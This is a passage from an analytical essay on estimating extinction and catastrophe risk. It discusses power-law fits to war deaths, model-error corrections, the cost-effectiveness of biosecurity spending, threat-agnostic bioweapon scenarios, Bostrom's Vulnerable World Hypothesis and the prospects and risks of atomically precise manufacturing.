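| Record | Curve | Annual risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Wars, 1816–2014 | Power law, deadliest tenth of years | 0.0122% |
| Wars, 1816–2014 | Generalized Pareto, deadliest tenth of years | 0 |
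| Conflicts, 1400–2000 | Power law, deadliest tenth of years | About 0 |
| Conflicts, 1400–2000 | Generalized Pareto, deadliest tenth of years | 0.035% |
| Conflicts, 1400–2000 | Power law, deadliest 32 years | 9 in a trillion |

Because the results were so unstable, Grilo put most weight on power laws fitted to progressively smaller sets of the deadliest years. Fitting about the deadliest half of all years gave a risk close to Clare's, and fitting only the 32 deadliest gave 9 in a trillion. Grilo thinks 32 points are enough for a reliable fit, but they are not independent events. The deadliest years in the adjusted data fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, so many of them probably belong to the Thirty Years' War.

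Their death tolls also depend on a guess about how many deaths went unrecorded. Grilo assumed that records from that period capture less than a tenth of the deaths and scaled up the recorded tolls to match. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, supplied the percentages and called them little better than a wild guess. Without the adjustment, the deadliest years are those of the world wars.

Grilo is right that a power law must fail at some death toll below the world's population, but the record does not show where. If the curve bends downward just above the toll of the world wars, the extinction risk from war is negligible. If it bends only near 8 billion deaths, Clare's estimate could be about right.

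### The chance that the model is wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader should not simply accept the figure, because it is the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability the reader wants is

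P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The second term, the product of these two probabilities, is one in a million. The correct estimate is therefore about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

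A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate from a statistical model that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals.

"Probing the Improbable" suggests dividing the question of whether an argument is sound into three parts: whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For war, the theory might be that past wars are a guide to future ones, and the model might be the curve chosen to fit their death tolls. If the theory has an 80% chance of being adequate, the model 60%, and the calculations a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has a 48% chance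 of being sound.

Grilo's smallest estimates have little effect on the formula's result if there is a 50% chance of a flaw in the argument. Suppose that if the argument fails, the annual risk of an extinction-level war is one in 100,000. Grilo's estimate of 6 in 100 trillion then becomes 5 in a million, and the power-law estimate of 0.0122% becomes 66 in a million. This reduces the ratio between the two estimates from 2 billion to 13.

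The formula does not provide the risk to assume if the argument fails, and that number now determines most of the answer. If the assumed risk is one in a billion instead of one in 100,000, Grilo's estimate falls to 5 in 10 billion. Grilo suspects that people tend to choose probabilities between 1% and 99% for events they do not understand, which could make their guesses far too high. The 10% guesses in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation could be too high for the same reason.

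Ord and colleagues argue that if an estimate close to zero contains an unknown error, the risk has probably been underestimated, since almost any alternative is higher. They also point out that a second, independent argument for a low risk reduces the problem, because both would have to fail. Curves fitted to the same 20 years are not independent arguments, because they all depend on those years being a guide to the future. Grilo accepts that the estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude and presents them as a starting point, to which a forecaster should add evidence about modern weapons. But overcoming a starting point of 6 in 100 trillion would take an extraordinary amount of evidence.

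### Old weapons and new ones

The September 11 attacks give some support to estimating severity without specifying the weapon. Clauset and colleagues' database classes them as unconventional, and few analysts would have listed them as a likely threat. Yet the sizes of earlier attacks, most of which used guns and explosives, implied a reasonable chance of an event that large. Clauset and Woodard got similar results using only data up to 1998, so a forecaster could have made the estimate before the attacks.

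But September 11 was only about six times as deadly as the next largest attack. Going from the Tokyo attack's 5,012 recorded casualties to 5 billion deaths means extending the line by a factor of about a million. An attack that large would probably kill people in a different way. A chemical attack mainly harms people near the release, while a contagious disease can spread from the people first infected. None of the 19 attacks behind the 0.5 slope started a pandemic, so the data include no example of the process by which an attack would have to kill billions.

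Clauset and colleagues offer a simple model of where a power law in terrorism might come from, and it shows how new technology could change the slope. Terrorists who plan for longer can kill more people, but they also give the authorities more time to catch them. Suppose the potential death toll grows with planning time t as e^(κt), while the chance of avoiding capture falls as e^(−λt). The attacks that take place then follow a power law with slope

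k = λ/κ

The slope is low when death tolls grow quickly compared with the risk of capture. If a technology doubled κ and left policing unchanged, the slope would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people would rise from one in 71,000 to about one in 270. Better policing would raise λ and have the opposite effect. The model is too simple to predict either number, but it gives a reason why a slope measured from attacks with old weapons might not hold for new ones.

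The process may also change in large wars. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied how the intensity of fighting varied within civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008. It found that escalation is fundamental to producing the largest conflicts, but that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large. A model based on smaller civil wars could therefore overestimate the severity of the largest ones. Weapons that kill millions of people in days might give leaders less time to de-escalate, in which case estimates based on past wars would be too low.

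Grilo replies that weapons also improved enormously between 1400 and 2000, yet the share of humanity that died in conflict each year shows no upward trend. This is good evidence that deadlier weapons do not automatically produce deadlier wars, but weaker evidence about weapons that armies have hardly used, because the record includes only two nuclear attacks on cities and no deliberately started pandemic. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly concludes in *Extinction of the human species* that every route to extinction would require events that were very improbable in the past or have no precedent, so the uncertainty is deep.

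Millett and Snyder-Beattie think their own figures are too low because their power laws leave out the spread of advanced weapons technology, which they regard as the main source of future risk. They used historical data anyway because estimates based on conjecture about technology would have been more contentious.

### What the estimate means for spending

Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to know whether preventing extinction is a good use of money. They considered spending $250 billion over a century to bring health systems around the world up to international standards. The cost of saving one year of life is

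C / (N × L × R)

where C is the $250 billion, N is the expected number of events in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the share of the risk that the spending removes. For extinction, they set R at 1%. They set L at 10^16, which is roughly 10 billion people living on Earth for another million years or more.

With the power-law estimates, N is between 0.00005 and 0.00014, and saving a year of life costs $18 to $50. The same spending would also prevent some smaller attacks, at a cost of at least $250,000 per year of life saved. Preventing extinction costs less per year of life almost entirely because L is so large.

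The table shows how the cost changes with the source of the risk estimate. One row uses the 2008 Oxford conference survey. Another starts from a 0.016% to 0.8% annual chance that research on dangerous viruses leads to a pandemic, and assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity. The last column gives the philosopher David Thorstad's revised figures.

| Source of the risk estimate | Original cost per life-year | Cost with a 5% discount rate | Thorstad's revised cost |
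|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.13–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 | $250–$1,000 |
| Virus research | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million | $60,000–$3.1 million |
| Power laws | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 | $35,000–$100,000 |

A discount rate gives less weight to benefits that arrive later, so at a 5% rate, benefits to distant generations count for almost nothing. Rich countries usually consider a year of healthy life worth buying if it costs less than $100,000. By that standard, the spending is worthwhile under the survey's risk estimate but not under the other two. Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate that someone who cares mainly about the near future should pay for it if the extinction risk is above 0.01% a year, which is about 70 times their power-law estimate for terrorism. Judging by the slope table, a k near 0.3 would be enough to reach that threshold.

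In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts their estimates of biological risk and, for the sake of argument, counts future lives fully, but argues that they overestimate how much future the spending would save. Better biosecurity does not prevent extinction from other causes. If the total risk is 20% per century, as some who worry about extinction believe, humanity would survive about four more centuries on average, far short of a million years. Money spent now is also unlikely to reduce risk in the distant future, so Thorstad counts only the reduction in this century.

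Together, these changes multiply the power-law cost by 2,000. The result is far above the roughly $100 per life-year that Thorstad gives as a benchmark for the best global health charities. If the total risk is only 1% per century, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000, which is still well above the benchmark. (The top of Thorstad's range for the survey should be $10,000, because the calculation starts from a risk ten times higher than the lowest one in the 2017 paper.)

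Thorstad also doubts that the population will stay at 10 billion. Some demographers project that if birth rates settle below replacement level, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If 30 billion more people each live 70 years, and the rest of the original calculation stays the same, the power-law cost would be about $85,000 to $240,000 per life-year.

A higher estimate of extinction risk from other sources therefore weakens the case for biosecurity spending, because fewer future lives can be expected even if the spending works. Thorstad notes that the benefits would be large again if total risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, since surviving this century would then secure a long future. The case for spending would then depend on that forecast as well as on the slope of the power law. At Thorstad's 20% background risk, a slope of 0.3 for terrorism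 would cut the cost per life-year from about $35,000 to $410, and a slope of 0.7 would raise it to about $3 million.

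## Scenarios that fix cost and skill, and changes that break the historical record

No known attacker has had a weapon that could kill 100 million people, so Binder and Snyder-Beattie proposed estimating how often somebody would make and release one if it existed. They wrote two *black-box scenarios* for this, in which they left the weapon unspecified.

Both scenarios begin in January 2025, when scientists publish a paper that inadvertently outlines a pathogen capable of killing hundreds of millions of people. In the ten-specialist scenario, making the pathogen takes ten PhD-level biologists two years of full-time work and $10 million, which suits a state or a large terrorist group. In the one-specialist scenario, it takes one PhD-level biologist two years and $1 million, which a small group or a lone attacker might manage.

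### An annual rate for each scenario

A simple estimate multiplies four inputs. The first is the number of *qualified actors*, the organizations or people with the necessary skills. The second is *exposure*, the share of them who know what the paper makes possible and could find the money and two free years. Multiplying these two gives the number of capable actors. The third is the intent rate, and the fourth is *success*, the share of attempts that cause a catastrophe.

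The values below are illustrative. The number of qualified people ranges roughly from Sotos's count of scientists after applying Sharkey's filter to Sotos's full count. The highest intent rates are within about a factor of three of the Jeffreys estimates for state programs and for a small pool of capable scientists.

| Input | Ten specialists, low | Ten specialists, high | One specialist, low | One specialist, high |
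|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified organizations or people | 100 | 400 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| Exposure | 10% | 40% | 1% | 10% |
| Intent rate per year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Success | 5% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Annual rate | 1 in 2 million | 8% | 1 in 20 million | 8% |

If every input is at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the annual rate is about 1 in 5,000 for organizations and 1 in 16,000 for individuals. The intent rate causes most of the spread because it varies by a factor of 1,000 in both scenarios, while no other input varies by more than a factor of 16.

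The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Suppose each range is a 90% interval, and the inputs are independent and each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90% interval for individuals then runs from about 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 270, a factor of about 3,400. Learning the exact number of qualified people would reduce that factor only to about 2,100, while learning the exact intent rate would reduce it to about 70. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore study intent, although it is the hardest input to measure.

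As with Sotos's formula, next year's risk is the average over all the possibilities, not the middle value. That average is about 0.13% a year for individuals, which is 21 times the middle value, and about 0.28% for organizations.

Organizations that could build the harder weapon could also build the easier one, so the total for the one-specialist scenario has to include them. At the middle values, the rates for individuals and organizations add up to about 1 in 3,800 a year, and individuals account for a quarter of that. The true total would be higher, because many small groups that could not recruit ten biologists could recruit one. If the number of capable organizations rose tenfold and nothing else changed, their rate alone would be 1 in 500 a year.

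Binder and Snyder-Beattie also wanted the rate to include accidents, which could easily exceed deliberate attacks. After such a paper appeared, some laboratories might make the pathogen to develop a vaccine. A single laboratory with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that started a pandemic would add five times as much risk as the middle estimate for organizations.

### What if the weapon never becomes possible?

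These rates assume the weapon is possible, so a forecaster still has to multiply them by the chance that it is. For example, if there is a 10% chance that a weapon like the one in the ten-specialist scenario is possible today, the average rate for organizations falls from 0.28% to 0.028%.

Over longer periods, the date when the weapon becomes possible also matters. Suppose it has a 1% chance of becoming possible each year, and so a 39% chance of arriving within 50 years. A weapon that arrives in the fortieth year is a danger for only ten years, so multiplying 50 years of risk by 39% would overstate the total. On average, the weapon would be available for 21% of the period. With a conditional rate of 0.28% a year, the expected number of catastrophes over the 50 years is about 0.03.

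### Asking experts about choices nobody has faced

Binder and Snyder-Beattie suggested surveying experts, since no database records what governments would do with a weapon they have never had. One survey would ask which countries would seek nuclear weapons if a whole program cost $10 million, employed ten scientists and needed no rare materials. The budget and staff match the ten-specialist scenario, but experts have studied the politics of nuclear weapons for decades, and their answers would not help anyone make a pathogen.

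The price in the question is far below what a first bomb has cost. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, or 2,000 times the survey's figure. One modern American thermonuclear bomb cost nearly $10 million in the same dollars. The survey in effect asks who would want nuclear weapons if a newcomer could get them for about what the United States paid for each additional bomb.

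Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about the real world in *Welcome to 2036*, a survey of 447 strategy and forecasting experts for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Of these experts, 85% expected at least one new country or territory to get nuclear weapons within ten years. Of those who did, 66% named Iran, 53% Saudi Arabia, 47% South Korea, about 30% Turkey, 24% Germany and 15% Poland. The 447 experts named an average of about two of these six countries each.

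Comparing experts' answers at the real cost of nuclear weapons and at $10 million would show how much the cost reduces demand. Nine states have nuclear weapons now. If experts thought 45 would seek them at $10 million, the present cost and controls would be stopping about four fifths of the states that want them. That would be a first estimate of latent intent among governments, which can't be estimated from the historical record.

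A government may seek nuclear weapons only to deter an attack, without wanting to use them. The request therefore includes a variant about a "cobalt bomb", a hypothetical weapon that would kill everyone. Experts would answer the question twice, with and without assuming that the $10 million nuclear weapon is also available. Suppose they thought 20 countries would seek the doomsday weapon if it were the only cheap option, but only three would if they could have an ordinary nuclear bomb instead. Most of the demand would then be for deterrence, and the three countries that still sought the doomsday weapon would be the most worrying. Repeating the questions for earlier periods, such as the 1930s, would give a larger sample.

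Several other questions in the request can be combined into an intent rate for states at war, including what share of wars have at least one side that would "take the world with them" if it could, and whether soldiers would obey such an order. Suppose a new war starts every two years, 2% of wars involve such a side, and its soldiers would obey a quarter of the time. If every side had the weapon, someone would use it at a rate of 0.25% a year. Researchers could estimate the frequency of wars from history, but the other two numbers would come mainly from expert judgment.

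Experts' answers are hard to check, because nobody will observe which countries would have bought a $10 million bomb. The sample also affects the result. About half of the respondents to Aylward and colleagues' survey were American, and roughly three quarters were over 50. Open Philanthropy's announcement of the projects it funded mentions no survey of either kind.

### Combining normal and abnormal conditions

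Even a well-measured rate can stop applying after a *regime change* in technology, norms or politics. A forecaster can allow for one by estimating a separate rate for each possible regime and weighting it by the chance that the regime is in force:

overall rate = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + ...

Here p is the probability of a regime and r is the annual rate in it. Suppose normal conditions have p = 0.95 and r = 0.0001, and a dangerous regime has p = 0.05 and r = 0.01. The overall annual rate is 0.000095 + 0.0005, or about 0.0006. The dangerous regime is unlikely but contributes 84% of the overall rate.

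The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Overall rate per year | Share from the dangerous regime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 | 84% |
| Normal rate is twice as high | 0.0007 | 72% |
| Dangerous regime is twice as likely | 0.0011 | 92% |
| Dangerous regime has a 1% chance | 0.0002 | 50% |

Doubling the normal rate raises the total by 16%, while doubling the chance of the dangerous regime raises it by 83%. But most historical data on attacks come from normal conditions, so collecting more mainly improves the estimate of the normal rate, which affects the total less. Even a long record contains no direct evidence about the rate in a regime that has never occurred.

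A forecaster also has to distinguish the chance that a regime begins in a given year from the chance that it is in force. If a dangerous regime begins, on average, after 100 years of normal conditions and lasts ten years, it is in force about 9% of the time. If it never ends, there is a 39% chance it will be in force 50 years from now. Wars end, but an invention usually can't be undone, so a 1% yearly chance of a dangerous invention eventually contributes more risk than a 1% yearly chance of a war that is equally dangerous while it lasts.

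### How likely is each kind of change?

Of these changes, great-power war has the most historical data. It could make governments more willing to use terrible weapons and start new weapons programs. Braumoeller, the political scientist who fitted a power law to war deaths, found that the rate at which countries started conflicts fell at the end of the Cold War. But according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war*, he found no downward trend over 200 years in the frequency or deadliness of war, and concluded that the present relative peace could be due to chance.

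The absence of a world war since 1945 is still some evidence that the risk has fallen. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking it equally likely that the chance of such a war is 2% a year or 0.2% a year. The chance of 80 years without one is 20% at the higher rate and 85% at the lower. After those 80 years, the forecaster should give the higher rate a 19% chance, and the expected rate falls from 1.1% a year to about 0.5%.

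Experts are much more pessimistic than this. More than 40% of the respondents to a survey by Aylward and colleagues expected another world war within ten years. The survey counted how many people expected a war, not how likely each of them thought it was, so the result can't be treated as a 40% probability, which would be about 5% a year. If everyone had put the chance at 45% and answered according to what they thought more likely, nobody would have predicted a war.

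There is less evidence about how likely the taboo on biological weapons is to collapse. If it collapsed and the number of state programs rose from five to 50, the risk from states would rise about tenfold even if no individual state became more willing to attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, came into force in 1975. If we count the 51 years since then as free of total collapse, the Jeffreys formula gives a collapse rate of about 1% a year, with a 95% upper bound of about 6%. This estimate applies only to an open collapse, because the Soviet Union secretly ran its largest program while the treaty was in force.

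The Stockholm research institute SIPRI judged that the treaty's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 reaffirmed the strength of the norm, but also showed how hard it is to build institutions that can support it. According to Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), a working group on the treaty will finish in December 2026, and member states will consider its recommendations at a review conference in 2027. A failed conference would be a reason to raise the estimate somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. Binder and Snyder-Beattie suggested studying how often other taboos have collapsed, as well as countries that came under extreme pressure without turning to such weapons, such as Ukraine in 2022.

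A first successful attack could also raise the rate of later attacks by showing others that the method works. One question in the request is how far suicide bombing, vehicle ramming and plane hijacking spread after one or two successful demonstrations. These histories could help estimate both the chance that a method catches on and how long the higher rate lasts. Suppose the normal rate is 0.001 attacks a year, but rises to 0.1 for the ten years after a first attack. Each first attack would then lead to one more on average, so the expected number of attacks would double. As with copycats in Sotos's model, the chance of the *first* attack would stay the same.

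A sudden fall in cost would increase the number of capable actors. Progress in AI could cause one, and so could a single scientific paper, as in the black-box scenarios. Prices of equipment and services give some warning of a gradual fall, but not of a discovery that removes the hardest step. Defenses may also improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the same AI capabilities can help both attackers and defenders, and cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology.

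These changes may also occur together. Suppose there is a 5% chance of war and a 5% chance that the taboo has collapsed, and the annual rate is 0.1 if both are true. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%, which adds 0.00025 a year to the overall rate. If the taboo always collapses during a war, the chance of both is 5%, which adds 0.005 a year, or 20 times as much. A forecaster who estimates each change separately and multiplies the probabilities could therefore miss most of the risk.

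### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

An invention that lets almost anyone destroy a city would be an extreme regime change. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial), and some are gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

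Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have tried to keep this secret, but other scientists would have rediscovered it, and governments could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries. Some people would have used the bombs out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen, and they would have destroyed many cities.

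The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three defining features: states cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out secret attacks, no world authority can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. *Devastation* means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. The population threshold is about 1.2 billion deaths, 12 times the threshold for a catastrophe in most threat-agnostic models.

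Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could destroy a city, civilization would not survive. This scenario is the threat-agnostic model with nearly everyone alive counted as a capable actor.

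A weapon does not have to be that easy to make if it kills enough people. Bostrom compares two weapons that each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape, but a pathogen that kills billions would probably destroy civilization within a few years. Taking that as a median of three years gives an annual rate of about 23%, roughly three times the highest rate in the table of black-box scenarios and over 1,000 times the middle rate for organizations. Part of the difference is that many more groups could find five semi-skilled people than ten PhD-level biologists. The rest would have to come from higher rates of intent or success. Bostrom's main evidence for these is that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought biological and nuclear weapons.

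Bostrom also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, whereas in Sotos's survival formula, halving each actor's probability halves the annual rate. The difference comes from uncertainty about how many willing people a future weapon would require, which might be one or thousands. If each power of ten is equally likely, halving the residual prevents devastation only when the required number lies between the old total and the new one, a gap of 0.3 of a power of ten. If the possible requirements span three powers of ten below the present total, the risk falls by 10%, and if they span six, it falls by 5%. Sotos's formula is the better guide when willing actors are so few that years pass between attempts, and Bostrom's estimate is better when there are thousands of them.

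Technology could also raise the intent rate without making destruction any easier. In another of Bostrom's examples, submarines are easy to track and nuclear missiles are easy to destroy on the ground, so whichever side attacks first survives. Ordinary leaders who wanted no war might then attack because they feared the other side was about to. A model based on how rarely people want mass death would leave out such attacks, because their motive is self-defense.

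### Is there any reason to expect a black ball?

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, who is more skeptical, objects in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, poison, hacking or anything else. Hanson quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. The most powerful weapons have become far deadlier, but they need large support teams.

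This is a good reason to doubt that small actors are gradually becoming more dangerous. It is weaker evidence against a sudden change, since nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a record of the damage done by explosives up to 1944. Nielsen recounts that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but his experience was with weapons that worked on different principles.

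Nielsen thinks the world's survival so far is a reason for optimism about accidents but not about deliberate research. If there were an easy way to destroy the world by accident, somebody or something would have stumbled on it already. But natural processes combine matter at random, and even billions of years are enough to produce only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, while a scientist who understands the principles can go straight to a dangerous one. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of coated magnesium, where fire is unknown and seems impossible. Once its inhabitants understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that spread across the planet. Until then, they could have learned almost nothing about the danger from their long survival.

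In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that each invention depends on earlier ones, so inventions are not random draws from an urn. Researchers could therefore map the possible technologies in advance and find the black balls before anyone develops them. Such a map could replace some of the guesswork about regime probabilities with evidence. But it would also be a threat assessment of every technology it covered, with the same information hazards that led Binder and Snyder-Beattie to leave the weapon out of their model.

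Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed share of humanity, and proposes that totalitarianism creates many of its members. The main example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. Because she is fictional, the example is not evidence of how often this happens. But if political conditions do change how many people want mass death, the intent rate also varies between regimes, and a forecaster who changes only the number of capable actors will underestimate the risk under some of them.

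Other critics object to the hypothesis because of the policies it could justify. Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a device that continuously records sound and video, and calculates that at about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call Bostrom's paper the most dramatic sign yet of where uncritically embracing security thinking may lead. They warn more generally that measures taken in humanity's name could serve a global security elite. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replied that critics often misread Bostrom, and that he considers such surveillance necessary only for certain technologies and discusses its dangers. Bostrom does say that a *general* ability to survive black balls would require it, but he doesn't say whether it would be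 worthwhile overall. The political objection is a strong reason not to build such a system on the basis of a guess, but it doesn't affect how likely a black ball is.

That probability depends almost entirely on judgment. Laplace's rule could estimate it from humanity's record, but someone would first have to decide what counts as one draw from the urn. If humanity has made 100 important inventions without a black ball, the chance that the next is one is about 1%, compared with about 0.01% if it has made 10,000. Hanson also worries that extreme but unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy, since equally extreme scenarios, such as a permanent world tyranny, could support the opposite conclusion.

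A forecaster can at least keep the guess about black balls separate from the estimate based on evidence. Suppose the known regimes give an overall rate of 0.0006 catastrophes a year, and a black ball would make a catastrophe almost certain within a year of its discovery. A forecaster who puts the yearly chance of discovering one at 1 in 1,000 will get a total of about 0.0016, and one who puts it at 1 in 100,000 will get about 0.0006. If both publish the two parts separately, readers can see that the forecasters disagree only about the chance of discovering a black ball.

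## Applying the models to atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would build ordinary-sized objects by guiding molecules into chosen positions, following a data file as a 3D printer does. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and set out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Binder and Snyder-Beattie expected their method to help with APM, but it is hard to apply because no APM system exists, so a modeler has no data on users, prices, accidents or attacks.

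Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short investigation that relied mainly on interviews with five specialists, describes the desktop "nanofactory" Drexler has in mind. Arrays of tiny machines inside it would join compounds of common elements, such as carbon and nitrogen, into a finished product. *Nanosystems* proposes that such a system could make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours) and double its own capacity in the same time.

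### From 18 atoms to a factory

According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted in 1986 that machines capable of atomically precise manufacturing would exist within 30 years, but none had been built by 2016. The Royal Society reported in 2004 that it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. In 2006, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed or error rates of a working system.

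Experiments have since supplied some of the missing evidence about the chemistry. The most relevant come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that receives Canadian government funding. Its researchers spread tall molecules across a surface and bring a flat silicon chip close to them. Each molecule can image the chip's atoms, add atoms to the chip, or pull them off. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), the company showed that it could remove a single chosen hydrogen atom.

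*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert et al., 2026) reports using the method to place pairs of carbon atoms, which succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). The team could also bond a second pair to the first, and their largest pattern had 18 atoms. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin et al., 2026) describes work on bare silicon, where the same tool deposited carbon only 54% of the time. A redesigned tool removed silicon atoms in all 163 attempts, and the team used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

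A factory is still very far off. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. Drexler proposed devices that each perform a million operations per second. If each operation places one atom, making a kilogram in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10^15 of these devices. Cowie and colleagues used one molecule at a time, at four degrees above absolute zero, and took a new image after each small movement.

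The error rate would also have to fall. At 93% success, nine placements in a row work only 52% of the time. Even odds of completing 1,000 in a row would require a failure rate below 0.07%. Correcting mistakes along the way would relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues removed some stray silicon atoms. But nobody has yet built a working machine part this way, run many tools in parallel, or made a system that can copy itself. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project to design and build a nanofactory, the first known comprehensive description of a possible route to one appeared only in 2025.

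AI might bring atomically precise manufacturing sooner. Drexler argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that deep learning has opened a path through protein engineering. He has long preferred to start with soft machines made of biological molecules and use them to build harder ones. The physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, so better protein design may speed up only the first step. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect nanotechnology to be the third stage of an AI-driven expansion of industry, after AI-directed human labor and fully autonomous robot factories.

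### Cheap weapons and new ones

The main concern about misuse is mass production. If a nanofactory could make nearly everything that modern industry makes, it could also make weapons, from common materials and without a large industrial base. It could also make more nanofactories. If each one took 10,000 seconds to produce a copy, 30 rounds of copying would turn one into a billion in about three and a half days, given enough materials and power. The cost of the first factory would then be a poor guide to the cost of the next.

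APM could also lead to new kinds of weapons, because designers could build and test prototypes immediately. Open Philanthropy guessed that drones and equipment for enriching uranium would be among the most worrying products. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* warns that wide access could let many people make things as destructive as nuclear weapons. APM could also reduce the danger if governments replaced their most destructive weapons with more precise ones or used the technology to improve medicine.

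Drexler has suggested designing nanofactories that can make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. If the restriction worked, millions of people could own a factory without any of them becoming a capable actor, but if someone found a way around it, many owners could become capable at once.

### Could self-replicating machines run away?

The best-known fear about nanotechnology is "gray goo", in which tiny machines escape and turn living things into copies of themselves. Robert Freitas, a co-author of both 2026 CBN papers, looked for physical limits on this process in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He calculated that if the machines took about 100 seconds to replicate and never ran out of material, they could in theory consume the biosphere in about two hours, but the waste heat would prevent this.

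Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of machines releases about 100 million joules, so the last round of copying would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. Over 20 months, that is about 10^16 watts, or roughly 5% of the sunlight that warms the Earth. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 5% more heat would raise the temperature by a little over 1%, or about 4°C. Freitas considered this close to the smallest warming that climate monitoring would detect immediately. Faster machines would be easier to notice, since a last round that took four months would warm the Earth by about 19°C.

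The limit depends on how much energy the machines waste. If they were 1,000 times more efficient, the last round could take 14 hours with the same 4°C of warming. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, and pointed out that living things, after billions of years of evolution, are not much more efficient than the assumed machines.

Freitas's result is reassuring about the destruction of all life, but less so about a smaller catastrophe. Machines could kill 100 million people after consuming a tiny fraction of the biosphere, and the heat they released might not measurably raise the world's average temperature. Defenders would need to look for the machines themselves, which Freitas also recommends.

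Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued in 2004 that manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A factory can make the parts for another factory without being able to move around or feed on natural materials. Somebody would therefore have to build gray goo deliberately, so it belongs in the misuse part of a risk model rather than the accident part. Phoenix thinks somebody will probably try to make it eventually, but both expect other dangers from APM to come first.

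### Which inputs carry over?

A modeler who already has a threat-agnostic model of biological risk can reuse some of it for APM.

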